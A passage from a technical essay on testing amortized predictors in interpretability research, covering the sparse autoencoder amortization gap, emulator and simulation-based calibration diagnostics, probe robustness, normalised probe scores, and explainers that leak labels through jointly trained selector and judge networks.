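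An activation of 1 along the third direction is the vector $(0.707, 0.707)$, and the correct code is $(0,0,1)$. The encoder's products are 0.707, 0.707 and 1. If the threshold is 0.4, the first two latents fire falsely and the reconstruction is twice as long as the original. Raising the threshold to 0.8 silences them. But then the encoder misses the activation $(0.5,0)$, where the first feature really is active at 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the losses are:

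| Activation | Encoder, threshold 0.4 | Encoder, threshold 0.8 | Per-item optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.707, 0.707)$ | 0.741 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.045 |

Untied weights fix the first latent. With weights of $(1,-1)$ and a threshold of zero, it outputs 0 for the first activation and 0.5 for the second. Weights of $(-1,1)$ fix the second latent in the same way.

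No choice of weights fixes the third latent in this way. With a threshold of zero, its product would have to be positive for $(1,1)$ but not for $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, which is impossible because the product for $(1,1)$ is the sum of the other two. A threshold above zero helps only if the activations are all of similar size. For an activation $(a,b)$ with $a$ and $b$ both positive, and very small $\lambda$, the correct value of the third latent is $\sqrt2\,\min(a,b)$. A network with a hidden layer can calculate this as $\sqrt2\,(a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b))$.

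### Why no single-layer encoder recovers every code

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem concerns $N$ features in a space with $M<N$ dimensions, where two or more features can be active together and an ideal solver could still recover every code. An encoder that applies one linear map and then ReLU cannot recover them all. The proof is short:

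1. Take $N$ activations, each with a different feature active, and write the encoder's outputs before ReLU in an $N\times N$ table, one row per activation. A correct encoder needs the true positive values on the diagonal and zero or negative numbers everywhere else.
2. Add the activations for features 1 and 2. Because the map is linear, their rows add up too. Latent 1 should have the same value as before, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to it. A negative contribution would make the value too low.
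3. The same holds for every pair of features, so every number off the diagonal is zero. Such a table has $N$ independent rows.
4. Every row is a linear function of an activation with only $M$ dimensions, so at most $M$ rows can be independent. This contradicts step 3.

An encoder with untied weights can therefore use a negative weight to suppress a false activation, as in the three-direction example, but the same weight reduces the latent's value when both features are active. The theorem does not apply in the plane, because codes with two active features are not unique there. For instance, $(1,1)$ is both the sum of the first two directions and $\sqrt2$ times the third.

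The theorem does not quantify the gap, so an encoder that fails on one code in a million is still consistent with it. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that single-layer encoders can recover most randomly drawn codes if their weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem does not cover encoders with several layers or repeated correction steps.

### Measurements of the gap

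O'Neill and colleagues then compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the recovered and true feature values. When they supplied the true dictionary, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and per-item optimization starting from the standard encoder's codes scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods. In that setting, per-item optimization with the autoencoder's own dictionary was about as accurate as the autoencoder.

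By their formulas for counting arithmetic operations, the extra accuracy takes more computation. One optimization step takes about as much as a full pass through the autoencoder. For GPT-2 Small, with 768-dimensional activations and a dictionary of 16,896 features, 100 steps therefore take about 100 times as much computation as one pass, and an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units takes about six times as much.

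*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) measured the gap on language models by keeping each trained dictionary fixed and swapping only the encoder for orthogonal matching pursuit. For each item, this method picks the direction that best matches what is still unexplained, refits the values of all directions chosen so far, and repeats until 64 features are active. The paper mainly studies a compact autoencoder with tied weights, in which each direction has only a few non-zero entries. On the small model Pythia-70M, per-item optimization reduced the reconstruction error of these autoencoders by 15% to 25%.

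For two larger models, Mendoza-Smith put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured how well it still predicted text. A score of 1 means as well as with the original activations, and 0 means no better than with zeros in their place:

| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, per item | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 directions, 7 non-zero entries each | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
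| 16,384 directions, 30 non-zero entries each | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 16,384 directions, 102 non-zero entries each | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 240 ordinary directions | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| 816 ordinary directions | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The dictionaries in the second and fourth rows store the same number of values. When both use their encoders, the ordinary dictionary leads by 0.060 on Llama. Per-item optimization shrinks that lead to 0.007 and puts the compact dictionary slightly ahead on Qwen. A researcher who compares dictionaries only through their encoders can therefore underrate a dictionary whose encoder is weak.

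The ordinary autoencoders gained little from per-item optimization. Their encoders have untied weights, and their 240 or 816 directions can fit into a 2,048-dimensional space without overlapping. Most sparse autoencoders have more directions than dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Larger autoencoders may therefore gain more from per-item optimization.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, got a much less favourable result for per-item optimization. They used artificial data and tested on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes predicted whether a given feature was strongly active with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 features. In the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, many of the directions were wrong, and replacing the encoder with FISTA hardly improved the recovery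 of the true features, whether FISTA started from zero or from the encoder's codes.

More data did not solve the problem for the autoencoders. Classical dictionary learning alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, its correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples, while the autoencoders' correlation stayed much lower. But classical dictionary learning's correlation also fell, to about 0.3, with 10,000 features.

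The two 2026 papers are compatible because they measured different things. A better solver can reconstruct activations more accurately from wrong dictionary directions without getting closer to the true features. If sparse coding with the learned dictionary is the reference procedure, the gap between the encoder and that procedure is the predictor's error, and the wrong directions are an error in the reference procedure. Optimizing each item separately can remove only the encoder's error.

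### Measuring the gap by refining the predictions

A researcher can measure the gap for any predictor whose reference procedure minimizes a loss:

1. Draw a random sample of items that the predictor was not trained on, and record the loss of its answer for each.
2. Optimize each answer separately, starting from the prediction and leaving everything else fixed, including the dictionary.
3. Continue until the loss stops improving. Cremer and colleagues compared averages over blocks of 100 steps and stopped after ten blocks without a new best.
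4. Subtract the final loss from the initial loss, and look at the largest improvements as well as the average.

Margossian and Blei suggest a quicker version with only a few steps. An improvement suggests that the encoder isn't flexible enough, although training may also have stopped at a poor solution. A lack of improvement is less informative, because on difficult problems the loss may start to fall only after many steps.

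Starting a second run from a neutral point, such as a code of zeros, helps detect a stuck solver. For sparse coding with the $\lambda$ penalty, both runs should reach the same loss, because every local minimum is a global one. With a fixed limit of $k$ active features, finding the best code is computationally intractable in general, so the measured improvement is a lower bound on the gap, since a better solver might find a better code.

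The solver must also obey the same restrictions as the predictor. Classical sparse coding allows negative values, as Wieciech and colleagues note, while standard sparse autoencoders do not. One signed feature can represent both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", where a standard autoencoder needs two. If only the solver can use negative values, part of its improvement comes from the larger choice of codes rather than from closing the amortization gap.

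The loss alone does not show whether the gap matters for the research question. For a researcher who wants to know which features are active, the useful measure is the number of latents that switch on or off during refinement. If many latents switch but the loss barely changes, several codes fit about equally well, so neither the original code nor the refined one is a reliable list of active features.

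A researcher can refine FastSHAP's predictions in the same way, but can check predicted patching effects only against exact patches.

When the gap is large, the researcher can train a more flexible encoder or refine the predictions that matter most. If the predictions are probability distributions, importance sampling can also correct them. In Mendoza-Smith's tests, the encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on one GPU, and matching pursuit processed 13,000. At those speeds, 100 million tokens take about a minute with the encoder and a little over two hours with matching pursuit. Matching pursuit is therefore slow for monitoring a model in use but fast enough for a single study.

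### Better fit and interpretability

Some researchers prefer simple encoders even though solvers fit better. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this preference to a concern that a more powerful method might extract features the language model does not use. If a single linear map can detect a feature, later layers can probably detect it too. A feature that takes 100 optimization steps to find may be a pattern in the activations that has no role in the model's computation. O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder to a simple one is too strict, since the activations themselves come from many layers of nonlinear computation.

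They also tested interpretability on GPT-2 Small. They trained a standard autoencoder, an autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder, and a sparse coding method that took 100 optimization steps per batch. GPT-4o both wrote and scored descriptions of 500 features from each. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two methods.

This comparison is good evidence that a more complex encoder doesn't necessarily make features less interpretable. It is weaker evidence about per-item optimization, which scored no better than the standard autoencoder, but which O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned well. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when only the codes change.

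But a lower loss does not guarantee more interpretable features. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders for image models, which process a picture as a grid of patches. Standard autoencoders often split one object among several features, because their loss treats each patch separately. Mencattini and colleagues added a term to the loss that encourages neighbouring patches to share features. On artificial data, this recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the features matched recognizable concepts more closely, but the reconstructions became less accurate.

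The improvement came from changing the loss. A weak encoder is a less dependable way to get interpretable features, because its errors depend on which directions overlap, as in the three-direction example. As a compromise for researchers who want codes that a simple encoder can also produce, Evtimova and LeCun add a penalty of $\gamma\lVert z-z_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2$ to the solver's loss, where $z_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's code. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the solution closer to the encoder's prediction.

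To test the objection directly, a researcher could compute codes for the same texts with the encoder and with the solver, using one fixed dictionary. People who don't know which method produced which code could then judge whether the features marked as active are present in each text. The most informative texts are those where a feature is active in one code but not the other.

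## Testing the predictor before relying on it

When the reference procedure minimizes a loss, a researcher can estimate a predictor's error by starting from its answers and minimizing the loss further. For patching effects, human ratings and most other measurements, the researcher has to run the reference procedure on new items and compare the results with the predictions. Statisticians who build emulators have long done this with a few dozen or a few hundred extra runs.

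### Diagnostics from emulators

For each untried input, an emulator gives a prediction $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, which indicates how large an error to expect. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) tests both numbers against new runs of the simulator. The paper's emulators reproduce their training runs exactly, so agreement on those runs is no evidence of accuracy. The new runs should cover the whole range of inputs on which the researcher plans to use the emulator.

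For each new run with result $y$, they calculate a standardised error, $(y-m)/s$. If the emulator is sound, about 95% of these errors lie between −2 and 2. A single large error may be a local problem, which a few more runs nearby can confirm. Several large errors of the same sign in one region suggest that the emulator has the wrong trend there. Large errors everywhere suggest that $s$ is too small.

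Errors at nearby inputs tend to be similar, so checking them one at a time can miss a problem. The joint test uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D=(y-m)^{\top}V^{-1}(y-m),$$

where $y$ and $m$ now list all the new results and predictions, and $V$ contains the variances and covariances that the emulator predicts for the errors. For a sound emulator, $D$ should be close to the number of new runs. Suppose two errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a predicted correlation of 0.9. If both errors are 1.5, $D$ is 2.4, close to the expected 2. If one is 1.5 and the other −1.5, $D$ is 45, although neither error is unusual by itself.

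Bastos and O'Hagan built an emulator of an artificial function from 20 runs and checked it on 25 more. Of the 25 results, 23 fell inside the emulator's 95% intervals, about as many as expected. But $D$ was 70.4, when its expected value was 25 with a standard deviation of 12.4. The emulator had overestimated the function's smoothness, and the training runs had poorly covered a region where the function changed quickly.

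Most predictors in interpretability don't supply covariances, so a researcher can't calculate $D$ directly. A researcher can instead average the standardised errors within each prompt, layer or attention head. The average of 20 independent errors has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the group averages are often much larger than that, the errors in a group share a cause.

### Checking how often intervals contain the result

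Suppose a researcher measures 200 new items and finds that 178 of the results are inside the predictor's 95% intervals. If the intervals were accurate, the expected number would be 190, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times0.95\times0.05}=3.1$. The result is almost four standard deviations below that, and a count this low would occur only about once in 2,000 tests, so the intervals are clearly too narrow.

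This calculation assumes that the 200 items are independent. If they are 20 heads on each of 10 prompts, and misses on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 8.0. A count of 178 is then only 1.5 standard deviations below the expected count and could easily be chance. To allow for such correlation, Bastos and O'Hagan find the expected spread by simulating correlated errors from the emulator. For their 25 runs, the spread was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 if the errors had been independent.

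Their second example was a simulation of light reflected by a plant canopy, with 150 training runs and 100 validation runs. Only 80 of the 100 validation results were inside the emulator's 95% intervals, and $D$ was 750 instead of about 100. Plotting the errors against each input showed that the simulator behaved differently once one input passed a certain value. They changed the emulator to allow for this, moved 50 of the validation runs into the training set and tested it on the other 50. Of these results, 94% were inside their intervals, and $D$ was 63.9, close to the expected 50. They had no access to the simulator to make new runs, so the second test used runs that had already helped to reveal the problem and was not fully independent.

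Many learned predictors return a single number with no interval. A researcher can add one by setting aside some measured items and finding the value that 95% of their prediction errors stay below. Testing the interval requires different measured items. An interval of constant width will probably be too narrow for difficult prompts and too wide for easy ones, so the researcher should also check its coverage separately for each group.

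### Simulation-based calibration

Some predictors return a probability distribution. For example, a physicist with a program that simulates the signal from two colliding black holes may train a network to estimate their masses from a signal. The network outputs an approximate posterior, the distribution of plausible masses given that signal. The correct posterior is usually unknown, but the physicist can simulate signals from known masses.

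Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this into a test:

1. Draw a true value from the prior, the distribution of values considered plausible before seeing any data.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Give the dataset to the predictor and draw, say, 99 samples from the distribution it returns.
4. Count how many samples are below the true value. This count, the rank, is between 0 and 99.
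5. Repeat with new true values and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the predictor is correct, the true value is effectively one more draw from the same distribution as the 99 samples. It is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them, so the histogram should be flat. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 repetitions per bar, or 400 for a histogram with 20 bars. With that number, bars of 12 or 28 are within normal variation. Other shapes point to particular errors:

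| Shape of the histogram | Likely error |
|---|---|
| High at both ends (∪) | The distributions are too narrow |
| High in the middle (∩) | The distributions are too wide |
| Rising towards high ranks | The samples are too low |
| Rising towards low ranks | The samples are too high |
| Sharp spikes at the ends | The samples are correlated with one another |

Interpretability researchers rarely have a simulator with known true values, but they can use held-out measurements instead. The rank of each held-out measurement is its position among samples from the predicted distribution. If the measurements are noisy, researchers should add noise of the same size to the samples before computing the rank.

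A predictor can produce a flat histogram and still make serious errors, because the histogram averages over all the test cases. For example, a predictor that ignores the data and always returns the prior produces a perfectly flat histogram. The equivalent in interpretability is a predictor that returns the same distribution of effects for a head on every prompt. Its intervals would have the right coverage on average but would provide no information about any particular prompt.

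*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how to catch such errors by ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the unknown value. The paper recommends the likelihood, the probability of the data given that value. In an example with three data points, it took a handful of simulations to expose a method that returned the prior, and about 20 to expose one that ignored a single data point. When the method ignored one of 20 data points, the error was still small after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood also exposed distributions that were correct for each of two unknowns but left out the correlation between them. That error matters to a researcher adding up the predicted effects of several components.

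*Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) recommends two quick checks to detect predictors that ignore their input. The first is to correlate predicted and true interval widths across datasets. The second is to feed the predictor pure noise and see how its output changes.

Even with better test quantities, simulation-based calibration does not guarantee a correct answer for any single dataset, because it averages over everything the prior allows. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to check a method conditional on the data a researcher has observed. Neither version detects a simulator that misrepresents the real system.

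### Overconfident predictors

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured how often such methods are overconfident. They tested seven methods on seven problems, including a queue, the spread of an infection, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves. Two of the methods were amortized, and five repeated the inference for each dataset. Training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each budget, they trained five networks per amortized method and checked coverage on at least 5,000 new cases. For the other methods, they had enough compute to check only 300 cases per budget, and not enough to test the two astronomy problems.

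Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Small budgets made this worse, but large budgets did not always prevent it. The amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than the others and were much easier to test. Evaluating one of them on the shared problems took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for a method that repeats the inference. Testing an amortized method also evaluates the exact network the scientist will use, while testing the other methods only shows how well the procedure works in general.

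Averaging the distributions from five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network, though coverage was sometimes still too low. Training each network on a different resample of the data was less dependable. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes that scientists later began using newer generative models for this purpose. These experiments don't cover those models.

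The physics study *Direct Bayesian Inference of Helicity Amplitudes from Detector-Level Scattering Data* (2026) had the same problem with a single network, whose errors were on average 2.2 times as large as its stated uncertainty. If those errors follow a bell curve, the network's 95% intervals contain the true value only about 63% of the time. In a test with 500 simulated cases, an ensemble's 70% intervals contained the true value 72% of the time, and its 95% intervals contained it 96% of the time.

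Hermans and colleagues argue that overly wide intervals do less harm than overly narrow ones, because narrow ones lead scientists to rule out plausible values. This principle is good for a researcher who wants to rule out a large effect, but less helpful for choosing which components to study, because very wide intervals don't separate important components from unimportant ones. The researcher should therefore report the width of the intervals along with their coverage.

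They also describe a simple correction for intervals that are too narrow. If the 95% intervals contain only 88% of the results and the 99% intervals contain 95%, the researcher can use the 99% intervals as 95% intervals. This corrects the average coverage, but only for items like those in the test.

### Testing on new kinds of items

Intervals that are accurate on problems like those in training can be wrong on others. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained one network to handle many statistical models, with 1 to 16 unknown quantities and 1 to 256 observations. A coverage test within those ranges would not show whether the network's intervals are also accurate for a model with 30 unknowns.

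A random split of the measured items can't reveal such a failure. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 prompts by putting different names into ten sentence templates. A random split almost certainly puts every template in both the training and the test set, so the test only shows that the predictor can handle new names. Other splits test broader uses:

| What the researcher keeps out of training | What a good test result supports |
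|---|---|
| Random prompts | Use on new prompts from the same templates |
| Whole templates | Use on new wordings of the same task |
| Whole tasks | Use on other behaviours of the network |
| Whole layers | Use on layers without any measurements |
| Whole models | Use on a new network without new labels |

Even with hundreds of prompts, a template or task is only one example of how templates or tasks differ, so it is better to hold out several and report the worst result as well as the average.

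Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, did this for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is reliable. They trained more than 2,000 probes, using 1,800 examples each, and tested them on question answering and summarisation. Their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the answers perfectly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

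| Method | Trained on the test dataset's own training data | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention-based probe, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

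In the leave-one-out test, the training data came from several other datasets, some of them for the same task. The middle-layer probe and the attention-based probe were equally good on familiar data, but with training data from a different task, one scored 0.35 and the other −0.27. Testing only on familiar data would not have shown which was better. The method in the last row uses only the probability the language model gave to its own answer, and it did better than all three probes in every test on new data.

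Averaging activations over the whole answer, instead of using only the last token, also mattered more on new data than on familiar data. It raised the score from 0.20 to 0.27 on new data, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 on familiar data.

For long answers, the middle-layer probe's score dropped from 0.32 to 0.03 in the leave-one-out test. Some of these drops depend on how answer quality is measured. When a language model judged the short answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.68 on familiar data and still scored 0.48 after training on a different task.

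Linear probes trained separately on each dataset could recover the relevant information, so the activations still contained it, but their relation to the quality of the answer had changed. The tests can't isolate the cause, because a new task usually also changes the length, subject and difficulty of the answers. Variety in the training data seems to help, since a middle-layer probe trained on several datasets from a different task did slightly better than one trained on a single dataset from the same task.

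Stacey and colleagues also combined the middle-layer probe with the probability of the answer, relying more on the probability the further an answer's activations were from the training data. For short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 on new data. It didn't work for long answers, where the probability was no better than chance. A predictor of patching effects could fall back on attribution patching in the same way, if attribution patching is accurate on the new prompts.

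### Choosing what to report

A useless predictor can have a lower average error than a useful one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 components have an effect of 2 and the rest have none. A predictor that returns zero for every component has an average absolute error of only 0.02. Another predictor estimates 1.5 for each of the ten important components and is wrong by 0.05 on each of the others. Its average error is 0.0545, almost three times as large, but it ranks all ten important components above the rest.

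Top-ten recall measures this difference directly. It is the share of the ten components with the largest measured effects that are also among the ten with the largest predicted effects. Calculating it for a prompt requires measuring every component on that prompt. For the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, this takes 144 patches, so ten prompts take 1,440.

A rank correlation shows how well the predictor orders the items. Researchers should calculate it within each prompt as well as across all items. If some heads have large effects on every prompt, a predictor that learns only each head's average effect can achieve a high overall correlation without predicting any difference between prompts. Correlations also don't reveal errors of scale, such as the common tendency of predictions to vary less than the measurements.

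To show how large the errors can get, the researcher can report the 95th and 99th percentiles of the error and examine the worst cases individually. Detecting rare failures requires a large sample. If none of 300 randomly chosen items has a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 50 items, it could be almost 6%.

Given these limits, the researcher could divide the 300-item audit from the earlier example into 100 prompts from familiar templates and 50 from each of four new ones. A correlation of 0.80 measured on 50 independent items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.88. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in correlation on one template, but not to choose between two good predictors. The researcher should decide what counts as a failure before looking at the results. If the predictor fails, the researcher can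 add the audit items to the training set, but will need to audit the retrained predictor on new items.

### Allowing for noise in the measurements

Noise in the reference procedure makes even a perfect predictor look inaccurate. As with Yang and colleagues' predictor, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the measurements' reliability corrects for this. The reliability is the share of the variance that isn't noise, and the correlation between two independent runs gives an estimate of it. If $r$ is one noisy measurement and $\bar r$ is the average of infinitely many, then

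$$\operatorname{corr}(p,\bar r)=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(p,r)}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}.$$

When single measurements have a reliability of 0.80, even a perfect predictor would correlate with them at only $\sqrt{0.80}=0.89$, a maximum called the noise ceiling. An observed correlation of 0.72 therefore implies a correlation of $0.72/0.89$, or about 0.80, with the noise-free values.

The correction depends on a good estimate of the reliability. The same observed correlation is corrected to 0.86 if the true reliability is 0.70, but only to 0.76 if it is 0.90. The noise in the test measurements must also be unrelated to the predictions, so these measurements can't share random draws with the training labels. The correction doesn't remove bias. A patch on a single pair of prompts doesn't need the correction because it involves no random draws.

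Measurement noise can also make correct prediction intervals look too narrow. Suppose the predictor's errors relative to the noise-free values have a standard deviation of 0.3, which its intervals correctly reflect, and the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 0.3. The differences between predictions and measurements then have a standard deviation of 0.42, so only 83% of the measurements will be inside the 95% intervals. Adding the noise variance to the predicted variance before checking coverage corrects for this.

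### Floors and ceilings

A score also needs a lower reference point, because simple information may already predict much of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing the score of a probe between a floor and a ceiling:

$$U=\frac{R^2-F}{C-F}.$$

In this formula, $R^2$ is the share of variance that the probe explains. The floor $F$ is the share that a chosen set of simple inputs can explain, and the ceiling $C$ is the share that the full input can explain. The result is 0 for a probe that explains only as much as the simple inputs and 1 for a probe that recovers everything the input contains about the quantity.

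Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. When the data shifted so that sampling error dominated, the probe's score for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which could suggest that the transformer's internal representation had got worse. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised scores were

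$$\frac{0.64-0.01}{0.82-0.01}=0.78\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.40-0.09}{0.47-0.09}=0.82.$$

The representation still held about the same share of the available information. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the information was still there but the probes failed to transfer. A researcher whose predictor does worse on new items can distinguish the two cases by training a second predictor on those items. If the second predictor does well, the first failed to generalise.

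Garg also recalculated published results on language models, using floors based only on the text of the input:

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor from the text | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | $R^2$ | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello board, squares labelled black, white or empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board, squares labelled by whose turn it is | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
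| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and social status of a user | Accuracy | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

An accuracy of 0.97 is strong evidence in the fourth row but almost none in the fifth. The floor for translations is low because the test used a different kind of sentence, where word patterns learned from number comparisons are useless. The conversations for user attributes were written to reveal those attributes, so a classifier that counted words and phrases did about as well as the probe. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether the language model represents them.

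The same calculation works for predictors of interpretability measurements. The baseline can be a table indexed by simple inputs such as layer, head and token position, like the 16-entry table that almost matched Li and colleagues' explainer. Suppose such a table explains 30% of the variance in measurements with a reliability of 0.80. Noise prevents any predictor from explaining more than 80%. A correctly scaled predictor with a correlation of 0.72 explains 52%, so it recovers $(0.52-0.30)/(0.80-0.30)=0.44$ of the possible improvement over the table.

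The 80% ceiling accounts only for noise. If the inputs don't contain enough information to reach it, the predictor has recovered more than 44% of what was possible. Underestimating the ceiling makes the predictor look better than it is. When the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors in either can greatly change the normalised score, so it is better to report the raw score, floor and ceiling. Even when the score is well above the floor, further checks such as control tasks and model swaps are needed to show that the predictor used the network's internal activations.

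## Predictors that leak the answer or report their own knowledge

A predictor can beat a simple baseline on new items and still not describe the network under study. An explainer trained together with the network that scores it can pass that network the answer in a private code. A language model that describes activations can answer from the input text or from facts it learned in its own training, rather than from the activations. Held-out tests don't reveal either problem, because these shortcuts work as well on new items as on old ones.

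### One pixel that identifies a digit

Some explainers select the features that matter most for classifying an input, such as a few pixels or words. To avoid testing many subsets for every input, researchers train a selector network to choose the features. There are no correct selections to use as labels, so they train the selector with the help of a second network, the judge, which receives only the selected features and predicts the class. The selector's loss falls when the judge's prediction is correct and rises with the number of features selected. Two popular methods, L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019), train the selector and the judge at the same time.

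Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on the handwritten digits of MNIST and let the selector pass only one of the 784 pixels to the judge. The judge still identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given whole images. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the pixel's position. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and then select, for example, pixel 1 for every zero and pixel 2 for every one. The judge learns this code because doing so lowers the loss that both networks share.

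Jethani and colleagues proved that the optimal selector chooses at most one feature if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. Each class can then have its own feature, from which the judge can identify the class, and selecting more features would only increase the penalty. If the class is uncertain, combinations of features can encode probabilities. The 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, and the judge can learn a different set of probabilities for each pair. More training would only bring the selector closer to such a code.

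### Features that only choose between branches

Joint training can also hide features that matter for every input. In one of Jethani and colleagues' artificial datasets, the label depends on features 1 and 2 when feature 11 is negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. The selector can use feature 11 to choose the right set without selecting feature 11 itself. The set passed to the judge can indicate which rule applies, so adding feature 11 would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

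In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting the risk of death in patients with chest pain. A jointly trained explainer would highlight the scan or the X-ray but not the blood test that determined which was more useful.

### A judge trained on random subsets

The remedy is to train the judge separately, on subsets that keep each feature with probability one half. The judge then learns what the values in a subset imply about the class, and it can't learn a code because the selector doesn't influence the subsets. Jethani and colleagues used such a judge to score the selections of any finished explainer (EVAL-X) and to train a new selector (REAL-X). Training a new judge on a finished selector's choices would not help, because the new judge could learn the code from them.

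On MNIST, the two kinds of judge gave very different results:

| Method | Training of the judge | Accuracy with the method's own judge | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | Joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random subsets | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. BASE-X uses the same optimization method and penalty as REAL-X but trains the judge jointly, so joint training probably causes the 30-point difference between them.

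REAL-X selected the branching feature every time in all three artificial datasets, while the other methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

The EVAL-X score of 11.4% for L2X should be read with some caution because it partly reflects an input unlike those used to train the judge. Training kept each pixel with a probability of one half, which leaves about 392 pixels (standard deviation 14), so the judge was almost certainly never trained on an image with only one pixel kept. One pixel's brightness would not identify the digit in any case, but a researcher whose explainer selects very few features should include subsets of that size when training the judge.

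Aahlad Puli, Nhi Nguyen and Rajesh Ranganath later gave a general definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024). An explanation encodes the label if the choice of features carries information about the label even once the values of those features are known. In the MNIST example, a black pixel in the corner is consistent with any digit, but an explanation method might select it only when the digit is a three. They proved that existing scores, including EVAL-X, can rank some encoding explanations above non-encoding ones, and proposed a stricter score called STRIPE-X.

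### Leaks that a separate judge doesn't prevent

Many explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and FastSHAP, explain one class at a time. If a researcher asks for an explanation of the true class and keeps only the highest-scoring features, the evidence against that class disappears. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, illustrate this with a hospital discharge summary that contains the words "denies chest pain". A model might predict a 55% chance of readmission from the full summary, but 80% if the word "denies" is removed. If the patient was readmitted, the shortened summary predicts the outcome better than the full one, even though it contains less information. The extra accuracy comes from using the true outcome to decide which words to keep.

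They proved that this kind of label leakage can occur when a method uses the true class, but can't on average when the method doesn't have access to it. Explaining the model's predicted class instead avoids leaking the true one, but can still make the predicted class look too likely for individual inputs. In tests on clinical images, biosignals and text, they found label leakage in widely used methods.

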